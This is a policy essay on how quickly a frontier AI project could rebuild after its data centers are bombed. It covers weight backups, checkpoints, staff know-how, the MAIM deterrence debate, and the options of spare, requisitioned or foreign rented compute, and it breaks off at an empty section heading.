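# Rebuilding an AI Program After Its Data Centers Are Destroyed

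## What does an AI project need, and what would bombing destroy?

An AI project is a company or state effort to train and run the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run one. The work runs on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in a few very large data centers. Since 2025, writers on security policy have debated whether rival states would attack those data centers to stop a project they feared. The delay from an attack would depend on what survived and how fast the project could replace the rest.

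The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Bombing a project's largest data center would leave the chips there wrecked, or flooded and without power, and may kill technicians on shift. The project would still have most of its researchers, who work in offices elsewhere, as well as its bank accounts, its orders for next quarter's chips and perhaps other data centers. It would also still have its trained model if someone had copied it to another site.

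In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, an ordinary cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. In September it announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). By then most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, but data stored only at the worst-hit sites was lost. Amazon was still replacing the hardware and gave no date for finishing, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Those six months are weak evidence of how fast a determined owner could rebuild, since Amazon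 could serve its customers from elsewhere and may have had little reason to hurry.

### The parts of a project

The chips that do the arithmetic are mostly graphics processors from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) projects that a single campus still under construction will have a similar number, about 1.8 million, and cost $58 billion.

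Chips can't run without servers to hold them, network equipment to connect the servers, cooling equipment to remove the heat, and a grid connection or on-site generators to supply power. Compute here means working chips together with the power and networks that serve them, so a project can lose compute even if all its chips survive.

The rest of the project consists of files, people and outside relationships. The files include the code, the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. The table sorts the parts by how a project would get each one back.

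| Part | What it is | How the project gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained model itself | Copy, if a second copy exists |
| Code and training data | Programs that train and run models, and the material they learn from | Copy, if a second copy exists |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, site technicians | Move the survivors to another site |
| Money | Revenue, investment, state funding | Still there, unless investors take fright |
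| Chips and servers | The machines that do the computation | Buy again, or rent |
| Network equipment | Switches and cables that join the chips | Buy again |
| Power supply | Grid connection, substations, generators | Buy generators, repair or rebuild the rest |
| Buildings and cooling | Data halls, chillers, pipework | Rebuild, or move into another building |
| Suppliers | Chip factories, cloud companies, utilities | Intact, unless the attacker hits them too |

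Bombing a data center mainly destroys items in the lower half of this table, which are the expensive ones. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $6.8 billion on computing, with the rest going to staff and all other costs. But an item's cost doesn't determine how long it takes to replace. A project with $50 billion in the bank still has to wait its turn for chips, but it can restore a file worth more than all its buildings within hours or days if someone copied the file before the attack.

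Which category an item belongs in also depends on circumstances. Chips fit under "buy again" only if someone has them to sell, and a rival state may be able to prevent the sale. Some slow steps under "rebuild" may not need repeating, since the owner of a ruined site may already have the permits and a grid connection. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that the time it takes to get a data center powered and running affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

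An AI project often does not own the data centers it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A strike on "Anthropic's data center" would therefore usually destroy another company's property. That company would bear much of the capital loss, and Anthropic would look for another lease.

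### Training and inference

A project uses its chips in two main ways. The first is training, which makes a model. The chips process a huge body of text and other data in batches, and after each batch the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors. In a large run, many thousands of chips share this work and exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections. The run lasts weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a record of the unfinished model from which the run can resume. If bombs destroy the machines, the project loses whatever it computed after the last checkpoint stored elsewhere. To resume the run, it needs another cluster that is large enough and has fast enough connections.

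Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Each copy of the model fits on a small group of chips and doesn't need to communicate with the others, so a company can spread copies over many sites. If it loses one site, it loses a share of its capacity and customers see longer waits or tighter limits, but the remaining copies work as before.

Training models and serving customers compete for the same machines. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic schedules its training around the hours of peak customer demand. A project that loses half its chips can therefore either turn customers away to keep its research going, or protect its revenue and delay its next model.

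Final training runs are also a smaller part of AI development than people often assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The sample is small, and the figures measure dollars rather than computation. Still, they suggest that the damage from a strike would go well beyond the interrupted training run. A checkpoint might save most of that run, but it would not replace the experiments that the lost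 chips would have run over the following year, although many of those could fit on smaller clusters that survived.

A single site may hold all of this. Epoch AI notes that a large data center can run many workloads in parallel and serve several users, so destroying one building would not necessarily end a particular model.

### The argument over sabotage

The current debate began in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that if a rival tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a great power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because its own survival would be at risk whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Since every such project is vulnerable, each state can expect to be sabotaged, which should deter them all. The paper calls this situation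 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument depends on what the paper calls the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging an AI project. It describes measures escalating from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers, and then to wider hostilities. It treats strikes as a late resort and considers them "likely unnecessary". It estimates that burying a data center for protection would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction.

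Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails at several points, one of which is rebuilding. Nuclear retaliation deters because it is almost certain to do unacceptable damage, but an attack on an AI project carries no such certainty. The owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training to another one. Developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites, leaving no single building worth hitting, and a sufficiently motivated military project could go underground. Wildeford and Delaney mark this point as uncertain, and they neither claim that sabotage would fail nor estimate how long rebuilding would take.

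That missing estimate matters because the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the thesis, says that MAIM aims to forestall dangerous development "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable. It adds that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". This argument is compatible with a bombed project eventually recovering. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence would slow AI progress without halting it for good, since better chips and algorithms will in time remove the need for giant data centers. A strike that sets a project back three years would give MAIM most of the delay it needs, but if the project could recover within months, the threat would have almost no force unless the attacker was prepared to strike again.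 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months, which is a useful threshold for judging estimates of delay. He puts the chance that MAIM will slow development by that much at about 25%. He multiplies three rough probabilities to get this figure, mostly about what Chinese and American leaders would believe and dare to do, so it is little help in estimating how fast a project rebuilds.

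### Restoration time and delay

Recovery time can mean two things. Restoration time is how long the project takes to regain the level it had before the strike. Delay is how much later it reaches a given milestone than it would have without the strike. The distinction matters mainly when a program is growing, as AI projects are. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

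Suppose a project has 100 units of compute and plans to double its fleet every year, to 200 units after one year and 400 after two. A strike destroys 50 units, but the planned deliveries still arrive on time. The project is back at 100 units after about seven months, which is its restoration time. If the milestone is 400 units, the project would have reached it in month 24 without the strike. With the strike, it has 350 units in month 24. Deliveries by then exceed 20 units a month, so it reaches 400 after a delay of about two months. If the milestone is instead a fixed total of computation performed after the date of the strike, the delay is about three months, because the project must also make up the work that the lost chips would have done.

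These results depend heavily on the assumption about deliveries. If the strike also stops all deliveries for a year, and the old plan then resumes where it left off, restoration takes 19 months and the project reaches 400 units 14 months late. The delay can also be longer than the restoration time. A project that rents 50 replacement units within a month has a restoration time of one month, but if its own construction program slips by half a year, it reaches 400 units six months late. Readers therefore can't infer the delay from a report that a program has been "restored". Analysts of damaged weapons programs also use the term "reconstitution", which can mean a return either to the old level or to the level the program would have reached by then.

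How far a strike sets a project back depends partly on the project's goal. To use a model that already exists, the project needs the weights, the code to run them and some suitable chips. If it has copies in a safe place, it could be serving users again within days on whatever machines it can find. To build a better model, it needs enough chips for months of experiments and for the final training run. A strike might therefore delay work on a better model by a year while barely interrupting use of the existing one. An attacker who fears what the rival's current model can already do would gain very little from it.

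The two delays are linked, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI model carry out AI research without human help. Those copies run on inference chips, so losing inference capacity would slow such a project's work on its next model as well as its use of the existing one.

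## Would the model weights and the know-how survive?

A model's weights are easy to copy. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, usually takes two bytes per parameter, or 4 terabytes in total, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, slow by data center standards, can send that file to another city in 53 minutes. An hour's warning of an attack would be enough to save a model that nobody had copied before.

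An unfinished training run takes up more space. Most projects train with a version of the Adam algorithm, which keeps two running averages for every parameter to decide how far to adjust it next, plus a more precise copy of the parameter. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts these extras at 12 bytes per parameter, and the less precise two-byte copy brings a full checkpoint to 14. The total is 12 if the engineers drop the two-byte copy, which they can recompute, and 16 if they keep it and also save the latest round of adjustments.

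| File | Bytes per parameter | Size for two trillion parameters | Time over a 10-gigabit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 2 | 4 terabytes | 53 minutes |
| Full checkpoint, smallest | 12 | 24 terabytes | 5.3 hours |
| Full checkpoint, as in *TierCheck* | 14 | 28 terabytes | 6.2 hours |
| Full checkpoint, largest | 16 | 32 terabytes | 7.1 hours |

*DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the extra data as essential for restarting a run. A project that had saved only the weights could still use the model immediately or train it further, as many people do with published models, but it could not resume the interrupted run exactly where it stopped.

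### Where the copies sit

Machines fail so often in large training runs that saving and reloading the model is routine. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers design checkpoint systems for failures like these, in which one chip or machine breaks and the rest of the data center still works.

The system that Han and colleagues built keeps one copy in the memory of the machine doing the work, a second in the memory of a neighboring machine, and a third in remote storage. They chose a neighbor in the same rack because whole racks rarely fail and short connections are fast. The remote copy is saved more slowly, but it is the only one that survives the loss of a rack. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies even more on local copies. Engineers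 at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, saved the state of the run to memory and disks inside the cluster after every training step, which slowed training by less than 0.9%. They wanted to avoid remote storage because it is slow to read from and sometimes fails.

These designs work well when a chip breaks, but they are nearly useless against a bomb. Even "remote storage" may not help, because in this literature the term means any storage outside the training machines, whether a cloud service in another region or a file system in the same building. Sending checkpoints to a different site as well would not be hard. Wan and colleagues cite intervals of 30 minutes or 100 training steps for saves to remote storage, and *BitSnap* (2025) gives a few hundred steps as typical. Sending a 28-terabyte checkpoint to another site every half hour would take a steady 125 gigabits per second, but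 sending one a day would take less than 3. *BitSnap* also reports compressing the weights 16-fold and the optimizer's data by half, which would reduce 28 terabytes to about 12. A project that sent one checkpoint a day would lose between one and two days of a run that lasts months, depending on whether the last transfer had finished.

Larger files are more at risk. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) is roughly 120 terabytes of text, which takes 27 hours to copy over the same 10-gigabit line. Images, video and unfiltered web pages take far longer. A project could collect much of this data from the internet again, but filtering it took months of work.

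The logs also matter, because they record what the researchers tried and what failed. Judging by Denain and Wu's figures, much of the spending on research computing goes into experiments, whose main product is a record of the results. A team that kept its weights but lost its logs would have to repeat some experiments or rely on memory.

If a saboteur had quietly corrupted a training run weeks before the strike, the backups of every checkpoint saved since then would contain the damage too.

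### The fire in Daejeon

Organizations sometimes lose files they could easily have copied. On September 26, 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while contractors were moving the backup batteries. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed 96 government systems. One was G-Drive, a shared drive where 125,000 officials kept their work. According to GovTech's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*, the drive had no backup, allegedly because it was too large. The government permanently lost 858 terabytes of data.

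Size was a poor excuse, since a 10-gigabit line could have copied all of it in eight days.

TechRadar's early report, *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, said that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. But a backup is only a copy of the data, and a service also needs machines to run on. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 had a disaster recovery system, meaning standby servers ready to take over.

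A year later, South Korea's state auditors reported that the fire had knocked out 709 systems (Kim Hae-sol, 2026, *NIRS fire was a man-made disaster*, Herald Business). For 237 of them, the center had kept the original data and the backup in the same server room, and the fire destroyed both. Only 54 had disaster recovery, and staff managed to use it for seven. The center had also left a large fire service database out of its backups because, as with G-Drive, it considered big, unstructured data unsuitable for backup. The auditors put the total cost at 351 billion won. Damage to the building and equipment made up less than a third of that, and the rest came from lost files and lost time.

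Even so, the government had restored 653 of the 709 services by November 1, five weeks after the fire, according to DiskInternals' *Government Services Recovery* (2025), which cites the Yonhap news agency.

The repair plan suggests that installing backup servers takes longer than copying data. New rules require off-site copies and set recovery targets from one hour for the most important systems to three weeks for the least important. ZDNet Korea's *One year after the NIRS fire* (Han Jeong-ho, 2026) reports that the government plans to be copying data live from 121 Daejeon systems to a center in Gongju by mid-2027, but will not finish installing the servers needed to run those systems until 2028. The data will be backed up for a year or more before all the backup servers are ready.

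An AI company has much stronger reasons to protect its weights than a ministry has to protect its shared drive, and it has better engineers, so it would be surprising if a leading project lost its main model the way South Korea lost G-Drive. It is more likely to lose the kind of files that the Daejeon center left out, which are large and messy and which no one in particular is responsible for, such as raw training data and experiment logs. The seven successful recoveries out of 54 are also a reason to distrust untested plans. AI engineers restart from checkpoints several times a day, but normally on the same cluster. Restarting on a different cluster, with a different number and layout of chips, means dividing up the saved state again, and a team that has never tried this may fail the first time.

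### Guarding the weights against thieves

Companies have a reason to keep few copies of a model's weights, because anyone who steals them has the model without paying for the research or training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sets out how companies could prevent such theft. According to Irregular's summary, it identifies 38 ways to attack and proposes five levels of security against thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

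Every server that holds the weights gives thieves another target, so the natural response is to keep them on a few closely watched machines. At the extreme, the only copy would be in one building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect weights as sensitive information, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. If a company followed this advice by keeping fewer copies, the sabotage they write about would do more damage, although they don't draw this connection.

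Selling a model pushes companies to make more copies of its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported a few years ago that, according to OpenAI, only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft held the weights, and everyone else reached the models through an online interface. Since then the leading companies have spread their work over several cloud providers. Every site that answers customers' questions needs a complete set of weights, so a model on sale to the public almost certainly exists in many buildings.

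A model that customers can't use yet is the most vulnerable. Companies guard a model more strictly while it is still in training or available only to their own staff, and they may keep it at a single site. A worried rival would also most want to destroy this kind of model.

A company can guard against losing its weights without making them much easier to steal. It can encrypt a checkpoint, store it on disks in a vault hundreds of miles away and keep the key somewhere else. A thief who takes the disks can't read them, and a bomb on the data center doesn't damage them. The company must then avoid losing the key, but a key is short enough to write on paper and divide among several people. Companies don't advertise whether they do this, but it costs so little compared with the model that a project expecting an attack would have no good reason to skip it.

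### Starting again from a published model

If every copy did burn, the project could download somebody else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use. In late 2026 the best of these come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. (Wildeford and Delaney put China's lag at about six months in 2025.)

How well an open model could replace the lost weights depends on who lost them. A leading American company would fall back by the months that separate the open model from its own, though it could close part of that gap by training the open model further with its own data and methods. A company that was never ahead of the open model would lose little. If a Chinese developer publishes its best model, users around the world already have copies, and no attacker could find them all.

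Published weights usually come without the optimizer state or the training data, so they are a poor substitute for an interrupted training run. They also lack any unpublished discoveries the bombed project had made. If the attacker was worried about a specific unreleased model with dangerous abilities, destroying every copy would deprive the project of abilities that no open-weight model would immediately replace. But other developers would probably reach similar abilities within months, and the project's own researchers would remember how they had built the model.

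### What the staff know

People have long asked whether nuclear weapons researchers could simply remember how they built the weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that "can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store and copy it like a file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by working alongside those who already have it.

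MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge more than outsiders realize. They draw on the history of weapons programs and the recollections of designers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making the plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

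MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from this that if all design work stopped, and the designers retired without teaching anyone, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. They call the claim qualified because a later generation would still have the documents and would know that a bomb is possible. But building one would be more like reinventing it than following instructions.

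The best-known evidence on the other side comes from an American experiment in the 1960s. Officials at the Livermore laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. They hired three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and gave them only unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the three came up with a credible design. But they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi mean concerns making real materials behave as the design requires. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a history written for the CIA's journal, lists specialists as one of many things a would-be nuclear state needs, along with processing plants, money and institutions that can manage large construction projects.

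The tacit-knowledge argument is mostly encouraging for a bombed AI project, because the problem arises when a program keeps its documents but loses its people, and a strike on data centers does the reverse. Such knowledge disappears when work stops for so long that experts leave and nobody replaces them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one part of dismantling an entire weapons complex, including materials and institutions, which is a much larger disruption than a year without enough chips.

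### Testing the argument on AI laboratories

The founding of new AI companies is close to a natural experiment in rebuilding from know-how. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's weights or data centers, and in March 2023 they released a chatbot that competed with OpenAI's. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose first employees came largely from OpenAI and Google, announced itself in July 2023 and released its first model that November, though the model was well behind the best of the time. Both companies had a fairly small group of experienced people, money and access to chips, and they rebuilt what they knew how to build in between four months and two years.

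A bombed project would be in a better position than either company was, because it would have its whole staff and probably its code. But training runs in 2023 were much smaller. Doing the same at 2026 scale takes more chips and more kinds of expertise, so we can't infer from these cases how quickly a whole frontier project would recover.

The leading AI companies each employ thousands of people and divide the work finely, which suggests that the know-how is spread across many people. Wan and colleagues' paper on ByteDance has 35 authors and covers only one system, the software that keeps training jobs running when machines fail. An attacker could also try to kill the researchers, as Israel did with Iran's nuclear scientists, but in AI no small group holds all the essential knowledge, and several rival companies employ people with similar experience.

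The ByteDance paper also shows what tacit knowledge looks like in AI. People learn by doing how to tell when a training run has gone wrong and whether to wait or restart. The company's engineers, who compare training a large model to a scientific experiment, stopped jobs by hand 9,582 times over three months to change the code or the data. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 separate starts in a ten-day stretch. A jammed job took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding the machines behind a silent calculation error took over eight hours of tests.

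But ByteDance then turned much of that experience into software. The system now checks machines automatically, removes suspect ones and goes back to older code when a new version fails. When it can't tell which machine in a group is faulty, it removes the whole group, because the engineers had learned that searching for the exact machine leaves thousands of chips idle. Once such a rule is in a program, it can be copied like any other file. ByteDance also published the method, so competitors can read it. Bomb designers had nothing comparable, because their work was secret and they could not run it thousands of times a month.

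In a later report, RAND discusses how to protect "algorithmic insights", the ideas that make training more efficient. It notes that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, but these insights are spread through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. RAND is concerned about theft, but this scattering also makes the insights very hard to destroy by bombing a building.

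Some knowledge would be lost. The attack may have killed technicians who knew the site's cooling system and its unreliable machines. That knowledge is worth less once the site is gone, but their general experience would have helped with the next one. Resignations could cause a slower loss. AI researchers choose employers partly for the computing power on offer, so a project's best people might leave for a rival if they could get little of it for a year. They would take their tacit knowledge with them, and a government that wanted to rebuild would have to persuade or pay them to stay.

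### The same result from fewer chips

While the project waits for new chips, researchers keep finding better ways to train and run models, so the project needs less computation for a given result. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which multiplies the chips a project has by the gains from better methods. A project with half as many chips that uses them twice as efficiently has the same effective compute.

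Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than this average. It dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

These figures measure the cost of running a model, so a bombed project can't apply them directly to its training runs. Part of the drop comes from cheaper chips, which the project would have to buy. Another part comes from small models that learn from the answers of large ones, and somebody has to train the large ones first. Training efficiency improves more slowly, so it is safer to assume a smaller figure.

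Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a particular training run to a third each year. A run that would have occupied 90,000 chips for three months before the strike would need only 30,000 for the same period a year later. A project that had lost two-thirds of its chips and never replaced them could then train that model on the remaining chips, a year late. Its rivals would have used that year to go further. Better methods therefore help a great deal in reaching a fixed level of ability, but much less in staying ahead.

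Finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips, so a project with a third of its machines would discover fewer improvements itself. It would still benefit from what others publish and from whatever it learned from new recruits.

### When the researchers are software

Files and know-how are getting harder to tell apart because AI now does a good deal of the research. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than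 1% in February.

For such a company, a backup of the weights also preserves part of the workforce. A new engineer takes years to become useful at this level, while the model can be copied in an hour with its skills intact. If the project also saved its code and notes, the restored model could read them and resume the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's worry that knowledge dies with its holders applies less to a model, which the company can store on a disk, at least for the skills the model has really learned.

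But after a data center burns down, human researchers can keep reading and planning, while the AI workforce can't do anything until someone finds it replacement chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of a 4-terabyte model fills 50 of them, and running it takes more memory still.

In 2020, destroying a laboratory's data center would have removed its equipment but almost none of its labor. At a company like Anthropic in late 2026, it would also remove the labor done by AI, which is a growing share of the total. The engineers could go back to writing code by hand, which is slow and which they now seldom do, or pay for access to a competitor's model if the competitor would sell it. If the project still had some chips, it would have to divide them between running its AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers wanted.

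## Could the project continue on surviving or rented computers?

After a bombing, a project's quickest source of computing power is the chips it already uses at other sites. The number it has left depends on how widely it had spread its work before the attack.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 99 sites in late November 2026, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. The largest was Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It had overtaken Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. The five largest sites make up 28% of the listed capacity. In September, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute. If that share is still about right, the top five hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

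Some projects depend on their largest sites much more than others. The table combines Epoch AI's site data with estimates from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of what four projects were using at the end of 2025.

| Project | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | At its two largest known sites | Left if it lost both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 350,000 | 78% or more |
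| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 620,000 | 64% or more |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 670,000 | 44% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 550,000 | 11% |

The first two shares are minimums because Google and Microsoft may use part of those sites for other work. All four shares are rough estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), New Carlisle held about 470,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents, but Anthropic's total is so uncertain that this could have been anywhere from 27% to 56% of it.

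Anthropic has probably become less dependent on the New Carlisle campus since the end of 2025, when the site made up over 40% of its power capacity, because the company's total capacity has grown faster than the site. Forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put Anthropic's total at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and the campus's 1,037 megawatts would be about a fifth of that.

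AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. By country, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower share for Chinese companies, just over 5%, but it excludes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. By that count, Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone was using.

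### Moving chips from customers to research

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half to serve customers. If it had lost half its chips, it could in principle have kept research at the same scale by cutting off every customer. The switch can be quick because the machines are already running and engineers only need to load different software.

However, the project can't move some of the serving chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Epoch notes that a developer may lack operational control over machines used this way. These machines made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic also uses different kinds of chips, including Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and a program tuned for one kind runs slowly or not at all on another until engineers adapt it.

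Customers also pay for the computers. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March 2026, up from $9 billion three months earlier. A state-funded project could do without such income, but a company that cut off its customers would need someone else to pay for its surviving chips and would lose those customers to competitors.

A project inside a large company has a reserve that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three times what DeepMind was using. About half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest is used to choose ads and recommend videos. If DeepMind lost every chip it had, Google could replace them from its own fleet, but this would seriously harm its other businesses. Meta is in a similar position. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents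 and used perhaps half of them to select posts and ads.

### What a government could requisition

Governments can draw on a much larger pool of compute. The five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. If three-quarters of those were American, replacing all of OpenAI's compute would have taken about a sixth of the remaining American compute.

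The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Such an order could require a cloud company to serve the bombed project before its other customers. Seizing the data centers outright would be harder. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court overturned the seizure within two months because no statute had authorized it. After an attack on American soil, though, Congress might pass whatever law the president asked for, and the cloud companies might cooperate without one.

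China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires companies and individuals to hand over civilian resources that the state requisitions, in return for compensation. Beijing would probably meet less legal resistance than Washington, but it would find far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one-eighteenth as many as Colossus 2. Much of China's compute also comes from Huawei chips, so a project with software built for Nvidia chips would have to adapt it.

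Simulations of strikes suggest that pooling a country's surviving chips in one project can make up for much of the lost time, but this assumes the government acts quickly. It would have to decide whose chips to take while banks, hospitals and the armed forces were asking for them too.

### Renting abroad

A cloud company installs chips in a data center and rents them out by the hour, or reserves a block of them for one customer for a year or more. The customer's engineers log in remotely, copy in the weights and code, and can start work in as little as a few hours if the chips are available.

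Computers that the project could rent are usually already in use. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the price of an hour on a graphics processor had risen about 30% that year. A bombed project would have to outbid other customers or persuade one of them to give up a reservation. A willing owner can rent out a whole data center, even to a direct competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI. It was to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. Because of this deal, damage to the Colossus sites in Memphis would now hurt both companies' projects.

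By MUFG's figures, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, one of the larger foreign sites, had about 280,000 in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 490,000 in October. Oracle had 84,000 at Batam in Indonesia. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 was due to open the first part of a site for OpenAI, with 250,000 H100-equivalents, in December.

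An American project that had lost a million chips could replace only some of them at these sites, and most of the capacity is already taken. A Chinese project has more to gain, because one campus in Johor holds several times as much compute as Horinger.

Chinese companies have rented foreign chips for years. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia servers outside China from American cloud companies. According to The Information, ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, because the export rules at the time restricted shipping chips to China but not using them from there.

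The practice later grew from renting servers to training leading models. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese companies were training their most advanced models in data centers leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. In March 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* cited a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a hardware cost that could exceed $2.5 billion. At Epoch's conversion rate for that generation of chips, the cluster would equal about 90,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger.

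These companies had months to negotiate and were not recovering from an attack. But their staff already know how to run a large model from another country, which is the skill a bombed project would need.

### American limits on remote access

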